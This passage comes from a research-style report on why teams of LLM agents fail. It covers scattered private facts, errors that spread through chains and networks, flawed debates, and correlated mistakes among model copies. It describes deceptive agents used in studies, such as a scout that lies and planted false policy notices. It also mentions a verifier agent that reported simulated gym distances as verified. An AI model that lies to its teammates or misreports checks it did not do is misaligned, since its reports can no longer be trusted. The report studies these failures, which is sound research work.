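Unsupported claims are those with no basis in either agent's half of the problem. In a street-map puzzle, a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed walls with their rows and columns swapped, then used them to build a combined map. Its partner corrected some coordinates but never questioned the walls, and the error carried over into the agreed route.

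An agent can miss facts that its teammate holds because it doesn't ask for them. Two copies of GPT-4o mini spent seven messages on a logic puzzle in which each held six clues. They announced their clues one at a time, guessed the rest without asking, and got one of 12 answers right.

Agents may never combine their facts, even after exchanging messages. In one maze, two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro stopped after four messages. They had agreed on a single move but had not written down a joint map.

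At the end of a task, an agent may accept an answer without recomputing it. In another maze, one copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro sent a single message in which it wrote out a combined map, proposed a route through a square that the map marked as a wall, and declared the puzzle finished. Its partner had no chance to retrace the route.

Two-thirds of failed runs had at least two of the four faults, and 13% had none. Missing questions were the fault most likely to occur alone.

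If these faults cause the tax, fixing them should reduce it. Sun and colleagues added four instructions to the prompt: cite the source of every claim, ask the partner a specific question in the second message, state the combined facts before proposing an answer, and have the other agent recompute before finishing. Together these recovered 38% of the tax (±14 points). The share was 27% for spatial puzzles, 41% for relational puzzles and 53% for constraint puzzles, although the last two figures have margins of error of more than 30 points.

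The researchers then removed one instruction at a time. Without the instruction to recompute, the prompt recovered only 10% of the tax. Without the instruction to combine facts, it still recovered 36%, almost the same as the full prompt, even though a failure to combine facts had been the best single predictor of the tax. The agents may have needed to combine the facts anyway to recompute. The size of the overall gain is also uncertain. The average score rises by 0.079 in the main results, but a comparison of 31 puzzles in the appendix shows a rise from 0.402 to 0.439, about half as much.

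### Facts that only one member holds

In the split maze, both agents know that their partner has the missing squares, but members of a real team may not know that anyone has information they lack. Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1980s with *hidden-profile* tasks, in which the facts everyone has favour a wrong choice and the facts that reveal the right one are scattered among the members.

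Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, use an evacuation as an example. Four agents must choose between North Hill, East Town and West City. All four know that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town offers shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Each also holds one private fact:

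- The river is just below the bridge to West City.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town.
- A large fire is blocking the supply truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which people can still reach by road. None of the private facts looks decisive alone, so the agents holding them have little reason to insist on them.

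On three tasks of this kind, including the evacuation, individual members of human groups chose correctly 12.5% of the time before discussion and 38.5% after it, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. GPT-4.1 agents went from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% when they had all the facts. Discussion closed a smaller share of the gap between the scores before discussion and the scores with all the facts for the agents than for the people.

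The researchers then built a benchmark of 65 tasks and tested 15 models. Groups averaged 30.1% after discussion, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%. The agents could use a private fact once somebody mentioned it, but they rarely asked what others knew and settled early on answers based on the shared evidence. Larger groups did worse. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the tasks, and the researchers kept only tasks that GPT-4.1 agents almost always failed before discussion and solved with all the facts. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence of how often such situations arise, but it is a fair test of whether discussion brings out the private facts.

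Repetition may lead a group to the wrong choice, because all members can mention a shared fact but only one can mention a private fact. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) found that a model deciding for a group gives extra weight to facts attributed to many members.

Anthropic ran a similar test in August 2026, with groups of four copies choosing between two options in scenarios such as hiring, investment and buying property. Each model took part in 400 episodes, and the group's choice was the option with the most votes after discussion. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of episodes, and groups of the other models in 17 to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Guessing would have been right half the time, so most of these groups did worse than guessing, because the shared facts had led them to the wrong option.

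The result for Mythos 5 suggests that a better model can close much of this gap. Li and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its reasoning skill alone reliably predicted how well its groups performed, but they tested older models from four other companies. Anthropic attributes the failures to agents that never share their private facts, or that stop pressing them once the others seem to agree, which is a form of premature consensus. It also warns against simply telling agents to give more weight to a lone dissenter, because a lying dissenter would then mislead them more easily.

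## How one agent's error becomes the group's answer

In a team that works in sequence, each agent builds on what the previous one wrote, so an early mistake can reach the final answer even if nobody makes another. Suppose a job takes n steps, each step goes wrong with probability p, mistakes are independent and never corrected, and a single mistake ruins the result. The job then succeeds with probability (1 − p)^n. If each step has a 5% chance of going wrong, a 20-step job succeeds only about 36% of the time (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36).

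Now suppose a check follows every step, and let d be the share of mistakes that the team catches and repairs. A mistake survives with probability p(1 − d), so the chain succeeds with probability

(1 − p(1 − d))^n

With d = 0.8, the rate of surviving mistakes falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance of success over 20 steps rises to 0.99^20, or about 0.82. At 100 steps, the checked chain's chance of success is back down to about 0.37.

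A check can also spoil good work. If it makes a share f of the right steps wrong, each step ends up right with probability (1 − p)(1 − f) + pd. With f = 0.05 and the other values unchanged, this is 0.9425, and twenty steps succeed with probability 0.31, which is worse than having no check. Right steps outnumber wrong ones by 19 to one in this example, so wrongly changing even 5% of them breaks more steps than the check repairs.

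### Where real teams depart from the chain

The formula assumes that any uncorrected mistake is fatal and that mistakes are independent. Real teams often survive a mistake by one agent, but a mistake can also reach several agents at once. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, using six team designs and three Qwen models on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. When they put an error into one agent's input, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average. When they put it into the text that every agent received, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points. In that case, the agents that might have caught the error had received it too.

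Using a stronger model did not prevent the damage. Teams using the largest model, with 122 billion parameters, scored highest in every design before the researchers added the error, but then lost 21 to 33 points. The size of the drop also depended on the team's design. With a 14-billion-parameter model, a decentralized team's score fell from 38% to 8%, while the score of a team that sent work back for revision fell only from 34% to 28%.

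Yu and colleagues also tried to predict these effects. They measured how strongly a change in each agent's input altered its output, then combined the measurements along the paths that messages take through the team. The predicted ranking of effects matched the measured ranking well, with a correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a simpler formula that ignored the agents in between. The method predicted the sizes of the effects less well, only slightly better than the simpler formula did.

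In practice d is also lower than the share of mistakes that somebody notices. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed team runs, most of them from the Who&When collection, back to the mistake that caused the failure. The median mistake occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 68 runs, the trace contained evidence against the mistake before the end, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven. In 19 runs an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

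A problem was flagged in 29 runs, but no response completely removed the mistake. Typically the team's new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the same loop came back in a different form.

These figures show how repairs fail but not how often, because Wang and colleagues looked only at failed runs and recorded the earliest mistake that reached the final failure, which leaves out any mistake that agents repaired. In 11 runs, human annotators had marked an earlier step as decisive, and in most of these the agents had fixed that mistake before a different one ruined the run. Wang and colleagues used Claude for their own annotation, and no human checked a sample. Not every failure came from a spreading error. In 25 of the 58 runs of the hand-built team in Who&When, a content filter stopped the orchestrator, and the harness then printed an answer that no agent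 had written.

### One planted error in a chain, a star and a mesh

Natural mistakes differ in kind and timing, so it is hard to compare how far they spread. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) therefore planted the same error in teams built on six popular frameworks. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a data-source migration into the first agent's instructions. At each step they counted the agents that repeated the notice or relied on it, excluding any that rejected it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up with the error, even in teams with a reviewer.

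They modelled the spread much as epidemiologists model an infection. Let s_i(t) be the probability that agent i holds the error at step t. Then

s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − ∏(1 − β s_j(t))]

where the product runs over every agent j whose messages agent i reads. β is the chance that one message from an agent with the error passes it on, and δ is the chance that an agent with the error drops it. The bracket has the same form as the formula for redundancy, because one successful exposure is enough.

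| Shape of the team | How the error spread | Chance of passing it on (β) | Chance of dropping it (δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain (one-way sequence) | One agent after another | 0.92 | 0.005 |
| Star (centralized) | Suddenly, once the agent at the centre had it | 0.67 | 0.000 |
| Mesh (decentralized) | To nearly everyone within three steps | 0.37 | 0.025 |

A single message was least persuasive in the mesh, but agents there read many messages. An agent adopts the error with probability 0.37 after receiving it from one colleague, and with probability 1 − 0.63³, or 0.75, after receiving it from three. The fitted values of δ are close to zero, so agents almost never abandoned the error once they had adopted it.

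The experiment's design made the error more likely to spread, however, because models are trained to follow their instructions, and the notice was part of them. When Xie and colleagues put a bare false claim into an ordinary message, it usually reached the final product in fewer than 12% of runs. When they presented the claim as company policy, it reached the final product in at least 85% of runs in five of the six frameworks. The apparent authority of an error seems to matter at least as much as the team's structure.

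In the two centralized frameworks, an error in the central agent reached every agent, but an error in a worker reached 15.9% of agents in one framework and 9.7% in the other, because it could spread only if the central agent accepted it.

Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct over time. They measure how much work was written under an error before it was corrected, which rose from 1.0 rounds when the correction came at step 2 to 3.9 rounds when it came at step 6. This amount would grow even if every correction worked immediately, so it shows that late corrections leave more work to redo, but not that agents resist them.

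Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, studied teams in which one agent keeps making mistakes. They either rewrote that agent's instructions so that it introduced subtle errors, or altered its messages to the others. Performance fell by 23.7% in one-way chains, by 10.5% in teams where agents talked as equals, and by 5.5% in teams with an agent in charge. The drop was largest in programming (22.6%), since one wrong line can break a program, and smallest in translation (4.7%), since a translation with one clumsy phrase is still usable.

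The strong result for teams with a leader does not show that such teams can withstand an error by the leader, because Huang and colleagues made only workers faulty. The leader also saw several agents' attempts at the same sub-task and could compare them, so the benefit may come from the duplicate work as much as from the chain of command. The study tested only two systems for each structure, all running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, so the percentages are weak evidence about current teams.

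Planted errors occasionally helped. In one debate system, planting errors in messages raised the score on a text-evaluation task by up to 12.1%, perhaps because an obvious error prompted the other agents to check again.

A link between two agents carries both corrections and errors. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) treats this as a mathematical problem, asking whether, for a given number of agents, any pattern of links makes the team reliable enough without letting an error spread through it.

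### What goes wrong in 3,211 failed debates

Agents that discuss a question can catch one another's errors because each one reads the others' answers. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined how this check fails. They tested groups of three, five or seven agents on eight sets of questions about finance, medicine, ethics, general knowledge, linked facts and programming, using open-weight models from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-OSS-120B.

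In the first round, each agent answered alone and stated its confidence. In later rounds, the agents read one another's answers, confidence and explanations and could revise their own. The debate ended when they agreed. If they still disagreed after five rounds, a moderator usually picked the answer. Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and 3,211 of those had gone beyond the first round.

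A language model summarised each of these failed debates and suggested labels for what had gone wrong. The researchers sorted the labels into six categories, and a debate could fall into more than one. They also asked people to describe the errors in 200 of the debates without seeing the categories, and 98.1% of the errors these people found fitted one of the six. The automatic labels agreed well with human ones, with an F1 score of 0.91 out of 1 (F1 penalises both missed and false labels).

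For comparison, Pitre and colleagues labelled 500 successful debates that had also lasted more than one round. These debates came from the six question sets that did not involve programming, so the last column of the table covers failed debates from the same six sets.

| Category | Typical failure | All failed debates | Successful debates, six sets | Failed debates, six sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
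| Recovery | The group keeps a wrong answer after a correction has appeared | 94.9% | 37% | 94% |
| Consensus | The group agrees too early or keeps switching | 83.4% | 51% | 93% |
| Coordination | A moderator or supervisor chooses badly | 53.0% | 14% | 53% |
| Tools and evidence | An agent misses or ignores the evidence it needs | 44.5% | 39% | 38% |
| Reasoning | An agent misreads the question or guesses | 43.3% | 35% | 35% |
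| Communication | An agent contributes little or nobody challenges a weak argument | 14.2% | 35% | 18% |

Most errors appeared in the second round, when the agents first saw one another's answers. In the first round, agents mostly misread questions or made unsupported guesses. In the second, these errors became rarer and premature agreement became more common. Later rounds had fewer new errors, but a larger share of them were failures to correct an earlier one.

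After agreeing too early, agents also ignored evidence more often. They were 2.8 times as likely to ignore a tool's result as agents at the same stage of debates without premature agreement, and 1.6 times as likely to ignore a correction. Their confidence didn't help them notice the error, since it rose more in debates that ended wrong (10.5 points) than in debates that ended right (5.5 points).

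Debates that ended after one round were right about 82% of the time, compared with 46% for longer debates. Agents tend to agree at once on easy questions, so this difference does not show that the extra rounds caused the errors.

Pitre and colleagues tested individual design choices by comparing groups that answered the same questions and differed in only one respect. Letting agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on the two sets of questions that require linking facts. Increasing the group from three agents to seven made no significant difference. Adding a supervisor reduced switching between answers but not the number of failures, and giving agents written roles had no detectable effect.

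Retrieval predictably helps on such questions, since a small model that has never learned a fact can't recover it by discussion. This benefit supports Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's argument that agents starting with the same text cannot give one another new evidence.

### Recovery and the first mistake

Of the 500 successful debates, 91.2% also contained at least one error, and the average was 2.4. Errors of reasoning and evidence were about as common as in failed debates. The largest difference was in how often agents kept a wrong framing of the question after a correction, which happened in 60% of failed debates but only 8% of successful ones. Pitre and colleagues conclude that groups succeed by recovering from their mistakes rather than by avoiding them.

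The labelling exaggerates this contrast. A group that ends with a wrong answer has by definition failed to correct it, so a 94.9% rate of recovery failures is almost automatic. The failed debates were also labelled with the knowledge that they had failed, while the model that labelled the successful ones did not know the outcome.

Another part of the study avoids this problem. A model that did not know the outcomes labelled 304 debates, one right and one wrong on each of 152 questions. Premature agreement was about equally common in right and wrong debates, and so was failure to resolve a disagreement on its merits, including when agents took a vote or one side fell silent. Groups that settle a dispute without weighing the evidence seem to be right about as often as wrong.

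The best evidence that recovery matters comes from comparing the majority's answer at the start and end of each debate, which requires no labels. Across the six sets of questions, 61% of debates began with a wrong majority, and 34% of those ended with the right answer. Of the 39% that began with a right majority, 91% ended with the right answer. The first answer mattered a great deal, but only because groups so seldom corrected a wrong one.

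The formula for a check that can also do damage fits these numbers if discussion is treated as the check. Discussion repaired a share d = 0.34 of wrong starts and spoiled a share f = 0.09 of right ones. It helped overall because so many groups began wrong. Of all debates, 20.7% moved from a wrong majority to a right answer, and 3.6% moved the other way. If p is the share of groups that start wrong, the two effects cancel when pd = (1 − p)f, which gives p of about 0.22. If the same rates held for stronger agents, discussion would do more harm than good once the first majority was right more than about 78% of the time.

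The rates vary by task, though. On medical questions, where agents could consult textbook passages, 56.2% of debates moved to the right answer and 0.4% moved away from it. On ethics questions, 3.3% moved to the right answer and 12.3% moved away from it.

The same counts may explain why larger groups did no better. In groups of three, a minority with the right answer lost in 11.4% of debates and won in 7.9%. In groups of seven, it lost in 17.7% and won in 2.5%. A larger group is more likely to include an agent with the right answer, but that agent has more other agents to convince.

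### Abandoning a correct answer

Discussion makes a group's answer worse when agents who are right give way to those who are wrong. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested this in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* with ten combinations of three agents built on GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The groups answered common-sense questions, exam questions and school mathematics problems. The researchers compared a vote on the agents' first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate.

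Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on common-sense questions. The largest drop was in a team of one Llama agent and two weaker Mistral agents, whose score on exam questions fell from 40% to 28%. Scores for three copies of GPT-4o mini, the strongest model, changed by less than a percentage point. Many of the other changes were small enough to be due to chance, since each score came from five samples of 100 questions.

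Agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to do so when no other agent shared their answer, which is also when their answer would have been most useful to the group. Agents that kept their answer in the first round of debate gave in to the others more often in the second.

Wynn and colleagues suspected that the agents were inclined to agree with each other, as chatbots often are with their users, so they told the agents to maximise a payoff earned only for correct answers. The agents still gave up right answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often. The prompt may have been too weak. Another possible explanation is that the agents could not tell which answer was right. An agent in that position can reasonably treat disagreement as a sign that it has made a mistake, and offering it a payoff will not improve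 its judgement.

Different test conditions may explain why the results from Wynn and colleagues seem to conflict with the overall gains that Pitre and colleagues recorded. In many of the debates Pitre and colleagues ran, agents could look up evidence, and most groups had more to gain because they began with a wrong majority. The agents that Wynn and colleagues tested had no access to new information, and the stronger groups began with mostly right answers.

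### Groups that cannot agree on a number

A group can also fail by never reaching an answer. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) studied agreement alone in *Can AI Agents Agree?* by choosing a task with no wrong answer. Each agent started with a whole number between 0 and 50 and in every round sent all the others a number and a reason. The game stopped when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeded if every agent then held the same number and that number was one of the starting values.

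Ordinary programs could easily agree on a number in this setting. Every agent sees every proposal, so a rule such as "take the lowest number" would produce agreement after one exchange. Yet only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded, even with no agent trying to disrupt the group. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of runs and groups of 16 in 33.3%. Most failures were timeouts, in which the agents never settled on a number, rather than agreement on an invalid one.

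The model made a bigger difference than the size of the group. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. A prompt warning that some agents might be malicious lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. No agents were malicious in either case, but the warning made agents hesitate. Neither model was among the strongest available, so the study does not show whether the best models have the same trouble.

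A simple rule in the harness can solve the problem. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, ran a similar game with Llama 3.2 3B and added hostile agents that tried to stop the others from agreeing. Classical theory guarantees that some algorithm can bring the honest agents to agreement as long as fewer than a third of all agents are hostile. Left to themselves, the agents often failed to agree even when the hostile share was well below a third.

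Anand and Pappas then had the harness remove the highest and lowest proposals in each round before showing the rest to the agents, and agreement rose to nearly 100%. Even with no hostile agent present, the filter raised agreement from 60% to 100% in ten trials, because the remaining proposals lay closer together. The hostile agents in this test always pushed towards the extremes, which the filter removes, and one that chose numbers in the middle might get past it. The filter also ensures only that agents agree, so on a question with a right answer, it could remove the only correct proposal.

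Larger groups do not always find it harder to agree. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) simulated populations that had to settle on one of two words. Agents met in pairs, each chose a word, and both gained points if the words matched. Each agent remembered its last five meetings. To simulate large populations, they first recorded how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible history.

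Nearly all populations converged on one word, and larger populations chose more predictably. For the pair "her" and "his", populations of Qwen or Phi agents settled on "her" and populations of GPT-4o or Llama agents settled on "his", though individual agents of all four models had nearly the same preferences. With another pair, Llama populations of six or more settled on the word that individual Llama agents had preferred less.

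In the word game, an agent only has to match its latest partner and doesn't have to recognise that the whole group has agreed. In the number game, agents have to agree on a value and also vote to stop.

### Detecting a source that lies

Agreeing more readily cannot protect a group of copies from a persuasive error, so the copies need some way to judge whom to believe. Anthropic tested this in the same August 2026 study that included the hidden-profile groups. One agent, the listener, made 10 to 15 decisions about a situation it could not see, such as which of two routes to take. Four scripted peers, called scouts, each reported on part of the situation. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered to the decision, and nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable.

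The listener could still find the liar, because the scouts' reports overlapped. If one scout reports that a road is clear and two others report a traffic jam on it, the listener has reason to doubt the first, and to ignore it if this happens again. Anthropic compared the models with two simple policies, one that averaged all the reports and one that excluded the liar as soon as two other scouts had contradicted it.

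As the scout lied more often, the accuracy of the Sonnet models' route choices fell to 0.62, while Mythos 5's stayed near 0.85. Newer models generally did better, and the models ranked in the same order in four different scenarios. As with hidden profiles, this weakness seems to shrink as models improve.

Anthropic notes that people rely on institutions as well as individual judgement to balance trust and suspicion. Sellers have reputations to lose, courts discount the word of interested parties but protect a lone witness, and reviewers check an author's claims. Teams of agents usually have none of these institutions, and an agent that misled its colleagues in one run may work with them again in the next with no record of what it did.

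Comparing reports also works only if the honest sources do not share a mistake. If two scouts were copies of one model and misread a road sign in the same way, the listener would distrust the scout that had read it correctly.

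## Copies that make the same mistakes and the same choices

Copies of a model share the same weights, so they tend to be wrong about the same questions. If one copy misreads a road sign, other copies that see the same sign will probably misread it too. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. They also tend to pick the same option when the team needs them to pick different ones.

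### How many votes a group of copies is worth

Researchers describe shared mistakes with a correlation. Suppose several agents answer the same questions, and each scores 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The correlation r between two agents' scores is 0 if an error by one makes an error by the other no more likely, and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same questions. When n agents answer and r is the average correlation between pairs, the effective number of independent votes is

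n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Survey researchers use this formula because people in one household tend to give similar answers, so ten people from two households give a pollster less information than ten strangers would. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applies it to repeated answers from one language model. If n independent agents are each right with probability s, the number of right answers has a variance of ns(1 − s). A correlation of r between agents multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1)r, because each agent's result varies with those of the n − 1 others. The group's share of right answers then varies as much as that of n_eff independent agents.

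If the correlation between agents' errors is r = 0.2, fifty agents count as 50 / (1 + 49 × 0.2) = 50 / 10.8, or about 4.6 independent votes. A hundred count as about 4.8, and no number of agents can count as more than 1/r, which is 5.

### Why a large vote stops improving

The effective number measures how much a vote fluctuates, but the vote's accuracy also depends on which mistakes the copies share. Suppose every copy gives the same wrong answer on 10% of questions, and on the rest each copy independently has an 8/9 chance of being right. Each copy is then right 80% of the time (0.9 × 8/9). A majority vote of five copies is right 89% of the time, because it removes nearly all the independent mistakes. Adding more copies can't raise accuracy above 90%, because the shared mistakes remain. If the agents were each right 80% of the time but made all their mistakes independently, a majority vote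 of five would be right 94% of the time, and a vote of fifteen 99.6%.

The errors in this example have a correlation of 0.44, but correlated errors do not always limit a vote. Suppose instead that each copy is right 60% of the time on half the questions and always right on the other half. Its average accuracy is again 0.80 and the correlation is 0.25, yet a large enough vote gets everything right, because each copy is more likely to be right than wrong on every question. More generally, *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as a group grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of questions on which its members are wrong more than half the time.

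Voting works better when a question has many possible answers, because the right answer can win without a majority. Bay and Yearick analysed 256 attempts by a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, at each of 500 mathematics problems. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. The model was right in more than half its attempts on only 20% of the problems, but the vote scored 45% because wrong answers were often scattered. The score settled after about 64 attempts. At least one attempt was right on 88% of the problems, so on nearly half of all problems the right answer appeared but lost the vote.

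A stronger model narrows the gap between finding the right answer and choosing it by vote, but does not close it. Llama 3 8B got 77% of school word problems right on a single try. With up to 10,000 attempts per problem, it found the right answer at least once on practically all of them, but the accuracy of the vote levelled off at 87%. When the model's most common answer is wrong, more attempts only make the vote more likely to pick it.

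These attempts did not influence one another. Bay and Yearick found that a problem's success rate hardly changed between sessions, so nearly all the correlation came from some problems being harder for the model than others. Such differences in difficulty also make redundancy less effective. If an agent succeeds on 10% of attempts, the formula for independent attempts gives 30 copies a 96% chance of at least one success. But if the agent succeeds 20% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half, its average is still 10%, and 30 copies will solve only about half the tasks.

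### How often models share their mistakes

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often copies of one model make the same mistake. Eight models answered each of 1,171 problems eight times, and Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers to a problem were identical. Two Qwen3 models could run with or without step-by-step reasoning on the same weights. On ten-option questions, two wrong answers matched about 60% of the time without reasoning and about 76% with it, compared with 11% for random guessing among the nine wrong options. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems with open-ended answers, the figures were between 10% and 26%.

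Reasoning made wrong answers more alike in all ten comparisons, but it also made them rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half the attempts were right fell from 37% to 14%. The two effects roughly cancelled, so on the main mathematics benchmark, voting closed about a quarter of the gap to a perfect score whether or not a model reasoned. Althoubi also tried to improve the vote by giving more weight to confident answers, but none of 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark reliably beat a plain majority.

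*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tried to separate the errors of copies voting on competition mathematics problems by giving them different strategies, such as starting with small cases or working backwards, and found that this did not help.

Different models also share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. In a larger set of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, and so did accurate models, even from different companies.

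Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so a fair comparison has to allow for accuracy. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) does this with a measure of the same form as Cohen's kappa. It compares two models' agreement, calculated from the probabilities they give to each option, with the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. By this measure, too, more capable models make more similar mistakes.

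A checker is also less reliable when it makes the same mistakes as the model it checks. When a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters marked written answers, it judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model got 41%. Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges they tested favoured models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy.

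Three studies calculated what panels of models are worth as voters. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had ten judges choose the better of two answers, and *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for products in online shops.

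| Panel | Average error correlation | Votes cast | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 0.39 | 9 | 2.2 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 0.21 | 10 | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.36 | 21 | 2.6 |

Kohli's panel of nine model judges was right on 72.0% of items, and its best single member was right on 71.8%. Nine judges with the same individual error rates but independent mistakes would have reached about 94%. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent mistakes would be expected to produce less than one such item. The test probably overstates the problem, because Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. Some shared "errors" may therefore be reasonable readings that the models have in common.

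Other tests have clearer right answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The SynthAVE panel did beat each of its members, so voting can still help. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) estimates the limit on voting accuracy for agents from different model families that are each right 80% of the time. At the correlations it measured, even an unlimited number of agents would still make 21% to 90% as many errors as a single agent, for an accuracy between 82% and 96%.

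### The symmetry problem

Copies can also fail without making any mistake in reasoning. Suppose two copies must each take one of two jobs, and neither can see the other's choice. If both reason from the same text to the same conclusion, they take the same job. If both choose at random, they split the jobs correctly only half the time. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, give the general limit. When N agents draw from one shared distribution over K options, the best possible chance that they all choose differently is

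(1 − 1/K) × (1 − 2/K) × … × (1 − (N − 1)/K)

When ten identical agents independently choose among ten jobs, the chance that they all choose different jobs is at most about 0.04%, while the chance that they all choose the same job can be as high as 100%. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) describes the simplest case, a game that two players win only by choosing different actions. Identical players who cannot communicate and never act at random provably cannot reach the best result.

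In Anthropic's August 2026 experiments, 30 agents started building a game at the same moment, and 18 created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked each member of a swarm to build something impressive, more than half chose either a ray tracer, which renders images by following light, or a compiler that can compile itself. These agents could exchange messages, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

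In the most wasteful example, agents competed for places in a job queue on a system with limited capacity. They had no way to coordinate, and they all wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. The agents' similarity is less clearly the cause here than it is with the branch names, since people competing for places may also flood a queue. But people would probably not all adopt the same tactic so quickly.

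### Deadlock and overload

Computer scientists have long studied this kind of conflict with a puzzle called the dining philosophers. Five philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at once, each waits forever for a second. *DPBench* (2026) had language-model agents play the philosophers. When the agents acted simultaneously, the share of runs that ended in deadlock ranged from 25% for GPT-5.2 to 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 13% for agents that acted at random. With a minimal prompt that did not state the goal, Gemini deadlocked every time. Most conditions had only 20 or 30 runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026) found a similar spread, with 87 to 90% for Qwen3-14B and less than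 54% for five other models.

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) studies a repeated version of the same conflict. In each round, three or four agents separately decided whether to use a resource that could serve only one or two of them. Larger models overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%. Three agents that each tried to use a one-place resource with probability one third would overload it in 25.9% of rounds, so the paper concludes that the models often do worse than coin flips.

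That baseline is too strict because it assumes the agents want to avoid overload. Mori and Johnson told their agents to maximise their own payoff, and an agent also scored a point by staying away when the others caused an overload. With three agents and one place, the balanced strategy under these rules is for each agent to go half the time, which causes overload in 50% of rounds. The smaller models' overload rate was close to that. Only the larger models did clearly worse, and Mori and Johnson did not hold everything else constant between the two groups.

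### A comparison with human groups

*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compares models with people in a game called Group Binary Search. Each of 2 to 17 players submits a number, and the group has 15 rounds to make the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round, everyone gets the same feedback, such as "too low by 30", but nobody sees the others' numbers.

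If three copies all respond to "too low by 30" by adding 30, the total overshoots by 60. If they all then subtract 60, it is too low by 120. Groups of models overcorrected in this way, changing the total by 1.39 times the amount needed on average, while human groups changed it by 0.77 times that amount. People also settled into different roles without discussing it. In groups of ten or more, 19% of the human players kept the same number throughout a game and let others make the adjustments, which no model ever did.

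In small groups with exact feedback, people took 4.3 rounds and the best model took 5.0. When the feedback was only "too high" or "too low", some models were faster, at 6.7 rounds against 9.3 for people, perhaps because an agent that doesn't know the size of the error can't overreact to it as precisely. People improved from game to game, but the models mostly did not. Groups that mixed different models did no better, so similarity is only part of the explanation. Maini and colleagues reduced the constant switching by training a small model to keep its number more often. The models in the main comparison, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, date from 2024 and 2025.

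### When likeness helps

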